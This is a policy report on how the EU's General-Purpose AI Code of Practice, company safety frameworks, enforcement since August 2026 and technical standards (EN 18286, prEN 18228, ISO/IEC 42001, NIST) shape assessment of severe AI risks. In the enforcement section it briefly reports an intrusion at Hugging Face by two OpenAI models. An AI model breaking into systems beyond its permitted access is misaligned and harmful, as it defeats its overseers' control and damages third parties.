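The Code's vague wording allows methods of assessment to change as AI does. RAND's study of novice hackers was out of date within a month of publication, and a law that prescribed the study's method in detail would have required providers to keep testing chatbots after agents had overtaken them. But the vague wording also means that a provider that wants to comply cannot tell from the Code when it has done enough.

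Secrecy makes it harder to agree on a method, because a provider cannot easily find out what its competitors do. Signatories must record why they chose a method and show the record to the AI Office on request, but the public gets summaries at most. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed scenario for a biological attack could help an attacker. Workshop participants suggested sharing the broad findings of risk models widely and restricting detailed scenarios, numbers and structural components to trusted technical bodies. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before they have a remedy, since they may otherwise keep quiet.

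Money and staff are also short. The workshop's participants considered both risk modelling and AI evaluation under-resourced, and expected both to struggle to keep up with new risks. In July 2025 the chairs who drafted the Code called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to implement the whole Act. Stan reported that enforcement began in August 2026 with a team of 36. More money would pay for larger trials, new test questions and second teams to repeat the work, but it would not settle what "combination" means.

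### Are rough methods good enough?

The workshop's participants increasingly saw the need for several models as an advantage, partly because different decisions need different models. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreeing on which safeguard works best may matter more than accurately estimating the total damage. Building a model is also useful before anyone adds numbers, because it shows where evidence is missing and at which steps an attacker is most likely to fail.

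An assessor can be wrong about the total damage from attacks by a factor of a thousand and still choose the better of two safeguards. If filter A would prevent 60% of successful attacks and filter B would prevent 20%, filter A prevents more damage whether the attacks would cost €10 million a year or €10 billion.

But the total matters when the filters differ in price. If A costs €50 million a year and B costs €1 million, A's extra protection is worth the extra €49 million only if the attacks would otherwise cost more than €122.5 million a year. An assessor who knows only that A works better cannot tell whether to buy it.

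Ranking different risks is harder than ranking safeguards against the same risk. If an assessor overestimates the number of cybercriminals, the error cancels out in a comparison of filters A and B, because it affects both equally, but not in a comparison of cyberattacks with biological weapons. Suppose the cyber estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction and the biological estimate by a factor of 100. Even if the cyber estimate is ten times higher, the biological risk may be greater. Ranking models is also unreliable, as the reversal between Qwen and GPT-5.6 Sol shows.

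Jackson and colleagues accept that the evidence has to suit the decision. Enforcing a limit may require cautious assumptions and an upper estimate, while choosing between safeguards may not. The Code requires the stricter kind of decision before release, because the provider must judge whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose that estimates of expected harm from all the reasonable methods range from €1 million to €100 million a year, and that the provider has grounds to think the methods cover every major route to harm. The provider can then go ahead if the limit is €1 billion, without knowing which method is right, but if the limit is €20 million, the decision depends on the choice of method.

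## How codes and company frameworks are used

Developers have to assess their models now, but experts have not agreed on a method. Most developers use both codes written for the whole industry and frameworks they write themselves. Laws in Europe and the United States give both legal consequences, although neither is itself a law.

### Four kinds of document

A statute, such as the AI Act or California's SB 53, binds every developer within its scope. A code of practice under Article 56 of the AI Act details how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under it. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers who don't sign still have those duties.

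Under Article 95 of the Act, companies can use a code of conduct to apply some of the rules for high-risk AI systems to systems that are not high-risk. A provider cannot use this kind of code, unlike a code of practice, to show that it has assessed systemic risks. In October 2023, the G7 countries adopted a separate code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, through talks known as the Hiroshima process. It lists 11 actions, such as testing models before release, but no authority can punish a company for ignoring them. Companies can report their progress through a questionnaire run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

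Company frameworks began as voluntary documents. The Code now requires its signatories to have one, and state law requires the same of large developers in California and, from January, in New York.

| | Who writes it | Whom it binds | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislators | Every developer in scope | Fines or orders |
| Code of practice (Article 56) | Independent experts, with the AI Office | Companies that sign | The company loses an easier way to show compliance, and may have breached the Act |
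| Code of conduct (Article 95 or G7) | Companies and public bodies, or governments | Volunteers | Bad publicity |
| Company framework | The developer | The developer | Bad publicity, or a fine where a law requires the company to follow it |

### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic published its first framework in 2023. The practice spread after May 2024, when 16 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later.

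In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted 12 companies with published policies in 2025, compared with 20 signatories. xAI released only a draft in time for the Paris summit. It promised a final version within three months but published it in August 2025, about three months late.

No authority enforced the Seoul commitments, and each company chose its own thresholds. But the Code adopted the commitments' approach in its rules on risk tiers and acceptable risk. A company that had kept its commitments would already have had an early version of the framework that the EU and California now require.

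### Who wrote the Code

Codes of practice were a late addition to the AI Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed applying untested rules to the most general models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Negotiators then added Article 56, which set a deadline of May 2025 for the first code.

The AI Office invited participants in July 2024, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session that September. Thirteen unpaid independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts and responded to four rounds of comments. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

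The chairs did not need a consensus, unlike the committees that write European standards. They could adopt rules that most participants opposed, and sometimes did. This made it possible to finish in less than a year, but left it unclear who was responsible for the result. There was no formal vote, and until July 2030 the chairs may not disclose details of the drafting without the AI Office's written approval.

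Model providers had more access than other participants. The AI Office invited them to separate workshops with the chairs, while most others could speak to the chairs live only at four large plenary sessions, where few got to speak. This extra access can be defended, since only providers have to carry out the measures and they know their models best, but it also gave the companies with the strongest interest in lenient rules the best chance to argue for them.

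The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the Code as adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply.

### What following the Code gives a provider

Under Article 55(2) of the AI Act, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Compliance with a harmonised standard, by contrast, "grants providers the presumption of conformity" for the duties that the standard covers.

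A presumption of compliance shifts the burden of proof. Suppose the Commission doubts that a provider tested its model thoroughly enough for cyber offence. If the provider followed a harmonised standard for such tests, the Commission must assume that it complied unless there is evidence otherwise. If the provider followed the Code, its records count in its favour, but the Commission decides the case on the facts. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

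The presumption covers only the obligations that a standard addresses, so a standard that covered only testing would not help a provider accused of reporting an incident late. According to the recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the AI Office must also find a standard suitable before the presumption applies.

Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does not guarantee compliance with the AI Act, but summaries often leave this unclear. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission tells signatories that they "can show they comply with the AI Act by adhering to the code", which is accurate but easy to read as a guarantee. CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports the Commission's opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. That opinion concerns the text of the Code, so it does not help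 a company that signs the Code and then ignores it.

The European Commission promises companies that sign the code less administrative work and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it can take those commitments into account when setting fines.

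An amendment in July 2026 removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity within the Union", which was in the earlier version of Article 56 (artificialintelligenceact.eu). On one reading, using that power would have made the Code the only acceptable way to show compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign. Under the new paragraph (EUR-Lex), the Commission only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Older guides to the Act may therefore be wrong on this point. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes.

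### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 in September, after eight names disappeared and one was added. None of the eight was a leading model developer, so the drop is weak evidence about the Code's influence. Most signatories do not make models advanced enough for the safety chapter to matter to them. Among those that might make such models, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all remain on the list.

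xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright rules an over-reach and argued that other parts of the Code would harm innovation. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint has some basis: the Code normally requires outside evaluators, for example, but Article 55 does not mention them. However, a company that considers such a measure excessive can decline to sign and meet the legal duty in another way. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also not on the list of signatories.

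A company that does not sign the Code must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means". The Commission's guidelines suggest comparing its own measures with those in the Code and explaining any gaps. For instance, a company that used no outside evaluators might show that an internal team with full access to the model had tested it and reported directly to the board. It would also have to explain why this check was good enough even though the company pays the team. Companies that do not sign can also expect more requests for information.

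### Interpreting the Code

Signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. In March 2026 it worked on harmful manipulation and on forecasts of when models will reach the next risk tier. At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office discussed how information about models' real-world use could support monitoring and risk assessment, according to CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

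These discussions can settle practical questions much faster than an amendment to the Code could. They also bring the regulator together with the companies it regulates, so an interpretation that suits the companies could become accepted before anyone else has questioned it. Publishing the reasons for each interpretation would reduce that danger.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, takes on a narrower problem: who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The Code requires providers to assign four responsibilities:

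- oversight of how the company manages risk;
- ownership of the risk, which means managing it directly;
- support and monitoring for the people who own it;
- assurance, meaning checks on whether the arrangements work.

The study analyses the wording and purpose of these rules, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers a checklist. Separating responsibilities matters most when a release is late. If the executive in charge of launching a model also decides whether its tests were adequate, nobody independent may be in a position to object. A reviewer can ask which person holds each responsibility and check whether any of them reports to another.

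### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. According to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), it can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

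The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

The recipients' names are not public. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed only that the recipients included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how these companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It also questioned more than 30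 companies about copyright.

Virkkunen said some providers had received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. Skipping the request saves work, but outsiders cannot tell which companies have answered the Commission's questions satisfactorily. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company may face a fine if it does not answer the second.

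The July intrusion at Hugging Face by two OpenAI models shows how much the AI Office still depends on what companies tell it. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the incident under the AI Act. But according to Gao, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the post. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints, reports from companies that build on others' models, and whistleblowers, which could bring in information that providers would rather not share.

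Staffing limits what the AI Office can do with its powers. Stan reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when enforcement began. The July amendment requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, but only within the normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee a particular number of staff. The same amendment gave the Office more to do. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the Office now also supervises many AI systems made by the provider of the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

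In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, from November 2026, the Office asks outside experts for advice on embedded evaluations of the most advanced models. If it could place its own evaluators inside companies, they would have the legal authority that METR and Apollo lack, but with 36 people it could cover only a few companies at a time.

### One framework for several laws

A developer that sells in Europe and California can write one framework for both by adapting METR's template. The August 2025 version drew mainly on the Code, and METR added material from SB 53 in November. The template marks which passages come from the Code, from SB 53, or from neither, so a company can see which law it might break by deleting a passage.

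The template follows the Code's sequence. Its additions for California include a section on reports about the internal use of models. SB 53 also requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. Some details are METR's own suggestions, such as running lighter tests each time effective compute (training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) doubles. That would trigger tests about three times between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

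The two regimes also differ in ways that a single text cannot remove:

| | The Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the framework | The AI Office gets an unredacted copy; the public gets a summary where necessary | The public, with limited redactions |
| Risks | Four specified risks, including manipulation, and any others the provider identifies | Catastrophic risks as the law defines them, which leaves out manipulation |
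| Levels of risk | Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached | Thresholds that the developer defines |
| Review | At least once a year | At least once a year; material changes published with reasons within 30 days |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaching the Act | $1 million per violation |

The simplest approach is to meet the stricter requirement in each row and put sensitive details in a confidential annex for the AI Office. But California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a promise made to satisfy the EU Code may become enforceable in California. Suppose a company promises in its public framework to give outside evaluators 20 business days, the period the Code gives as an example, but allows them only 12. California does not require 20 days, but the company may have broken SB 53 by failing to do what it published. This gives companies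 a reason to keep separate documents, or to publish only what the law requires.

METR warns that it does not consider the template state of the art or believe that the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. The Code requires a state-of-the-art framework, so a provider that only filled in the template would probably not meet this requirement.

### Voluntary schemes outside the EU

The US federal government relies on a formally voluntary scheme. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), Lawfare argues that the result works like licensing. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic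 withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

A company that knows the government can block its product has a strong reason to volunteer. That power makes the American scheme stricter in some ways than the Code, which does not require approval before release. The American scheme is also much less predictable. A provider can read the Code and prepare, but in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information.

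Governments also continue to ask companies for pledges. In November 2026, several governments and companies backed a declaration in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) stresses that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA objected that the text is too weak. It sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. In that respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which set a deadline for publishing frameworks, so anyone could check which companies had done so.

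### Do companies keep their promises?

The broadest evidence concerns earlier promises that companies made to the White House in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A low score may reflect secrecy as much as inaction, especially on security, where companies have good reasons not to publish details, but without disclosure outsiders cannot check whether a company kept its promises and so cannot rely on them.

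Whether a company has kept a promise to publish on time can depend on what counts as a "release", and the company that made the promise also interprets that word. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, in what it described as an experimental release, and published its model card, the document describing the model and its tests, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

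A dispute over SB 53 was also about interpretation. In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group, The Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3 Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. A regulator who wanted to punish a breach would first have to establish what the company had promised in its own framework.

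Some evidence also favours the companies, such as OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pause in releasing new advanced models. The overall record suggests that companies often keep their promises, but are less reliable on deadlines, measures that outsiders cannot observe, and commitments vague enough to be interpreted in their own favour.

Codes and frameworks can be written and revised faster than laws. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to law, while the Code took less than a year, and a company can revise its framework in weeks. That freedom also lets a company weaken a commitment, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

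Penalties can make companies' promises more reliable, but they also affect what companies promise. A fine of $1 million is 0.005% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, so it will rarely delay a model's release. The embarrassment of an official finding may matter more. Either one gives a company a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break. California's law does little to prevent this, because it lists the subjects a framework must cover but leaves most of the substance to the developer. The Code leaves less room for vagueness, because it requires measurable tiers and sets quality requirements for tests.

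## How technical standards are made and what they cover so far

The Code and the state laws leave developers to decide how to run most tests and how much risk to accept. Technical standards could settle some of these questions. A technical standard is a document from a recognised body that sets out terms, requirements or methods for many organisations to use in the same way. Companies can usually choose whether to follow one. Even the standards that support the AI Act "are not mandatory", according to a Commission spokesperson quoted in Kroet's April 2025 report, though following them makes it much easier to show compliance.

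### Four kinds of standard

Standards for AI can do four different jobs:

- A vocabulary standard defines terms. ISO/IEC 22989, for example, defines basic AI concepts. ISO and IEC are the two main worldwide standards bodies, and they write their AI standards together.
- A management standard tells an organisation which procedures to have, such as who approves a release and which records to keep.
- A test method tells a laboratory how to measure something, so that another laboratory can get a comparable result.
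- A performance threshold sets the result that is good enough.

A management standard for motorcycle helmets requires the factory to keep records of each batch. A test method specifies the speed at which a laboratory drops the helmet and the surface it hits, and a threshold limits the shock that may reach the head inside. Without a set test and threshold, a factory with perfect records can still make a useless helmet.

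A standard that sets a threshold also needs to specify the test method. When institutes from three governments gave Llama 3.1 the same reading test, only the American team's score was above 80. If a standard had set a pass mark of 80 without specifying the instructions given to the model, the model would have passed in one country and failed in the other two.

### The European route

A European standard becomes "harmonised", and so carries the presumption of compliance, only if the Commission has asked for it and later cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A standard on the way to that status goes through six steps:

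1. The Commission sends a request that specifies which legal requirements the standards should cover. Its request for AI lists ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. A committee drafts the text. CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies whose members are national standards organisations, set up a joint committee called JTC 21 for this work in June 2021. Commission officials attend its meetings and check drafts against the Act, but do not write them.
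3. The national organisations hold a public enquiry, in which they collect comments and vote on the draft. To pass, it needs the support of enough national members, and those members must represent a large enough share of the population.
4. The national members hold a formal vote on the revised text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. Their members in 34 countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, must adopt it as a national standard without changing it.
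6. The Commission reviews the published text and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. An annex shows which clauses cover which legal requirements.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, points to rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards "form part of EU law" even though private organisations develop them. The Commission must therefore verify that a standard satisfies the law before citing it.

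A published standard can take months to gain legal effect. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the first standard written for the AI Act, on 12 July 2026, and the citation that gave it legal effect followed on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. A company that adopted the standard in August could use its procedures but had no presumption of compliance until October.

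CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a quality management framework that covers governance, documentation and control throughout an AI system's life. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure.

### How the timetable slipped

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, but the EU did not publish the final AI Act until July 2024. The committee therefore began drafting standards for a law whose text was still changing.

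A presentation by the committee's secretariat in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) gives other reasons for the delay: the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The JRC, the Commission's science service, had already reported after the Act's adoption that members struggled to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover.

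In the second quarter of 2025 the Commission adopted a new request with a deadline of August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect the same month, so companies would have had no time to prepare even if the committee had met its deadline.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes what the two organisations called exceptional measures, taken in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its public enquiry, the members would skip the formal vote. The new target was the end of 2026, which was later than the Commission's deadline.

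Skipping the vote saves time but lowers the quality of the standard. If national members support a draft but point out errors in it, the committee publishes it and deals with their comments in the next edition. Companies could then spend months building procedures around a clause that the committee already plans to change.

EN 18286, the first draft to reach the enquiry under these measures, could not use the shortcut. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed on both criteria, the number of members in favour and the share of the population they represent. It attracted 1,288 comments, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to discuss disputed ones.

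The process took 41 months from the first request to the first citation. EN 18286 also covers one of the easier subjects, quality management, since companies in other industries have used standards for it for decades. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's government, still showed the standards on risk management, cybersecurity, data quality, bias, logging, transparency and human oversight as drafts.

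Postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest has since relieved some of the pressure, but the process still has critics. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What the draft on risk management requires

The draft closest to risk assessment is prEN 18228 ("pr" marks a draft), published for comment as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The committee finished it in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission for review. The public enquiry opened on 7 May 2026 and was due to last 12 weeks, according to the Serbian standards body (ISS, *naSRPS EN 18228:2026*, 2026). Germany's standards body took comments on a German and English edition from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

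iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as the standard's planned publication date. If the Commission then takes three months to cite it, as it did for EN 18286, companies will have about five months to use the standard before the first high-risk rules apply.

The draft adapts risk management from product safety, and takes some of its definitions from the standard for medical devices. It defines risk as the AI Act does, and it concerns risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Its process runs as follows:

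1. Write a risk management plan, make sure that staff are competent, and set criteria for which risks are acceptable.
2. Describe the system's intended purpose and the misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee.
3. Identify hazards, risk scenarios and the situations in which people are exposed to a hazard, then estimate each risk.
4. Compare each risk with the criteria.
5. Reduce risks in a set order of preference and check that the measures work. (In product safety, a safer design normally comes before a protective device, and a warning comes last.)
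6. Judge the risks that remain, first one by one and then together.
7. Collect information after release and act on it.

The draft also has clauses on test plans, tests under real-world conditions and test reports.

If software that ranks job applicants marks down career gaps, its provider might identify this as a hazard. In one scenario, an employer rejects everyone in the bottom half of the ranking without reading their applications. People who took time off to care for a child are then exposed to the hazard, and the harm is that they lose jobs they were qualified for. The provider could remove career gaps from the data, test whether the rankings still disadvantage parents, and decide whether any remaining disadvantage is acceptable.

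The draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". For example, one provider's software might shortlist parents 5% less often than equally qualified applicants who are not parents, and another's 15% less often. Both providers could follow the process correctly and accept these results, if each had justified its own criteria. The Code also leaves this decision to providers, so the standard would not fill that gap in the Code even if it covered general-purpose models.

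Its sequence of steps resembles the Code's, but a developer could not simply apply it to a general-purpose model, because the analysis starts from an intended purpose, which a model used for thousands of purposes does not have in any useful sense. The analysis also counts damage to property or infrastructure only when it can affect people's health, safety or rights, whereas California's law counts $1 billion of property damage on its own.

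The third reason is that the draft and the Code define "state of the art" differently. The draft defines it as what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice", which need not include experimental research. The Code defines it as going beyond best practice. A risk model that uses language models to estimate thousands of probabilities might be too experimental to count under the draft, yet a provider could argue that it meets the Code's definition. A company that writes one procedure for both documents should therefore state which definition it uses.

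The standard will depend on other standards that are also unfinished. For some of its requirements, the draft refers to a companion standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. By July, the committee had listed those subjects as three separate standards, so the reference will need updating.

### Why general-purpose models have no harmonised standard

All the work under the Commission's request concerns high-risk AI systems, not the duties of general-purpose model providers under Article 55. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption of compliance can also extend to general-purpose models, and the Commission must request standards "without undue delay". But it must request standards on model providers' duties only "as applicable", which allows the Commission to wait.

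*EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, November 2025) reported that the Commission was putting off these standards to test the Code and gather feedback on its use first, which might leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. There is no sign that the Commission has issued a request for the standards since then.

The date is plausible given the experience with high-risk systems. If the Commission requested standards in January 2027 and the first was again cited 41 months later, the citation would come in June 2030. A committee could work faster by reusing definitions and procedures from the existing drafts, but it would also face harder questions, because researchers still disagree about how to test for manipulation or loss of control.

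Many companies will have to follow both sets of rules. Suppose a developer builds a recruitment service on its own general-purpose model. It can use EN 18286 to show that its quality management for the service meets Article 17. It can rely on the Code or other adequate evidence, but not on EN 18286, to show that it has assessed the risk of the model helping someone make a biological weapon.

### What the ISO, IEC and NIST documents specify

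Companies not covered by the EU's high-risk rules can still use international standards. The ISO and IEC committee on AI had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which specifies a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. Under the standard, a company sets policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, checks whether its procedures work and corrects those that do not. Outside auditors can certify the management system.

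Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence that a company has a working system for making decisions, not that a particular model is safe. An auditor can check that someone assessed the cyber risk before release, but the standard does not specify which hacking tasks to test, how many attempts to allow or what score should stop the release.

The European Commission says that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, which is why it asked for EN 18286. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office first indicated this mismatch in May 2024. CEN and CENELEC have considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but they do not intend it to be harmonised. A provider already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse some of its procedures for a high-risk system, but the certificate gives it no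 presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks. According to the catalogue entry in ELOT's *Information technology*, it helps organisations that develop, sell or use AI to build risk management into their other activities. A company can use such guidance to manage the risk of losing customers as well as the risk of hurting people, whereas the European draft excludes risks to the organisation itself. An assessor who uses ISO/IEC 23894 for a severe-risk assessment should therefore separate risks to the company from risks to people, or a lawsuit that would cost the company €10 million could be ranked alongside a threat to the public.

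Several newer projects sound more relevant to general-purpose models. One will give guidance on risks in generative AI, and a series will cover AI testing. ETUC reports that the committee has also approved a project on evaluating large language models, which will define testing methods and performance criteria for uses such as healthcare, finance and education. The project's announced subjects include bias and security, but not weapons or loss of control.

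Another project concerns "AI-enhanced nudging", in which an organisation uses AI to steer people's choices. It comes closest to the Code's risk of harmful manipulation, but it is meant to help organisations design nudges responsibly. An assessor would still need a way to measure how far a hostile group could use the model to shift votes.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes voluntary guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which lists 12 risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and suggests actions for each. A developer can use the list to check for risks it has overlooked, but has to design the tests itself.

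Two NIST drafts go into more detail. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (second version, January 2025) recommends that developers anticipate how people could misuse a model, then measure and manage that risk before release. The other, from January 2026, covers automated benchmark tests of language models, from choosing the benchmark to reporting the results. Both describe good practice in general terms without setting a threshold for dangerous abilities.

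| Document | Status | What it provides | What the developer must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 | Quality management for high-risk systems | How to test for severe risks |
| prEN 18228 | Draft; publication planned for March 2027 | A risk management process for AI systems | The acceptable level of risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 | A management system that auditors can certify | Which tests to run and when to stop a release |
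| ISO/IEC 23894 | Published in 2023 | Guidance on managing AI risks | Methods and limits for each risk |
| NIST's framework and generative AI profile | Published in 2023 and 2024 | Four functions, a list of risks and suggested actions | Test design and thresholds |

The existing standards can help a developer organise an assessment and keep records that a reviewer can follow. But none of these documents sets a test method or a threshold for the Code's four specified risks, so the developer has to find tests elsewhere.

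### Industry reports as early drafts

Standards committees often start from practices that companies have already written down. For severe AI risks, the main industry source is the Frontier Model Forum, the association of large AI developers. It has published reports on subjects such as cyber risks, risk thresholds and assessments by outsiders. These reports are not standards, because no recognised standards body has approved them and no company can be certified against them.

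These reports can still matter legally, because California's law and the Code both refer to industry best practice, and a joint report by several developers is good evidence of it. But the members are describing their own practices, so a regulator that relied only on their reports would let the largest companies set the baseline for everyone.

The reports are also less specific than a test method. To turn the report on cyber risks into a standard, a committee would have to specify the agents' tools and prompts, the tasks, the number of attempts and the computing budget. It would also need a rule for changing them, since a budget that suits one model may be too small for the next.

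## The case for and against standardising assessment methods now

A standards committee could write such details into test methods now or wait until researchers agree on more of them. Bertuzzi reported that the European Commission has chosen to wait. In Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, instead calls for mandatory standards now, including evaluation procedures and criteria for unacceptable risk.

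The case for starting now rests on four premises:

1. Regulators need results that they can compare.
2. Comparable results require common methods.
3. Today's methods are good enough to write into a standard.
4. Standards bodies can revise a standard as fast as models change.

A standard for the whole assessment, from scenarios to pass marks, depends on all four conditions being true. A standard that only defined terms would depend much less on the quality of today's tests or on quick revision, because definitions go out of date more slowly than tests.

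### What regulators gain from comparable results

A sceptic could reply that regulators don't need to compare companies. The test under the Code is whether the risks from a particular model are acceptable, and the AI Office can judge that by reading one company's evidence closely. A ranking could even mislead, since the least dangerous of five models may still be too dangerous to release.

Without a standard, each company chooses its own assessment methods, and the more careful company can look worse. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One gives its agents a small computing budget and reports that they complete 5% of a set of weapons-planning tasks. The other spends three months improving its agents' tools and reports 20%. A regulator that sees only the scores will worry about the second company, which then has a reason to put less effort into testing next year.

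Common standards also save reviewers' time. According to the *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which supervises American reactors, operators assess accident risk using a standard that the agency has endorsed, and independent peers check the assessment against it. NRC staff can then concentrate on the main assumptions and the concerns the peers raised. The AI Office has even more reason to want such an arrangement because its staff is small.

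### One method or several

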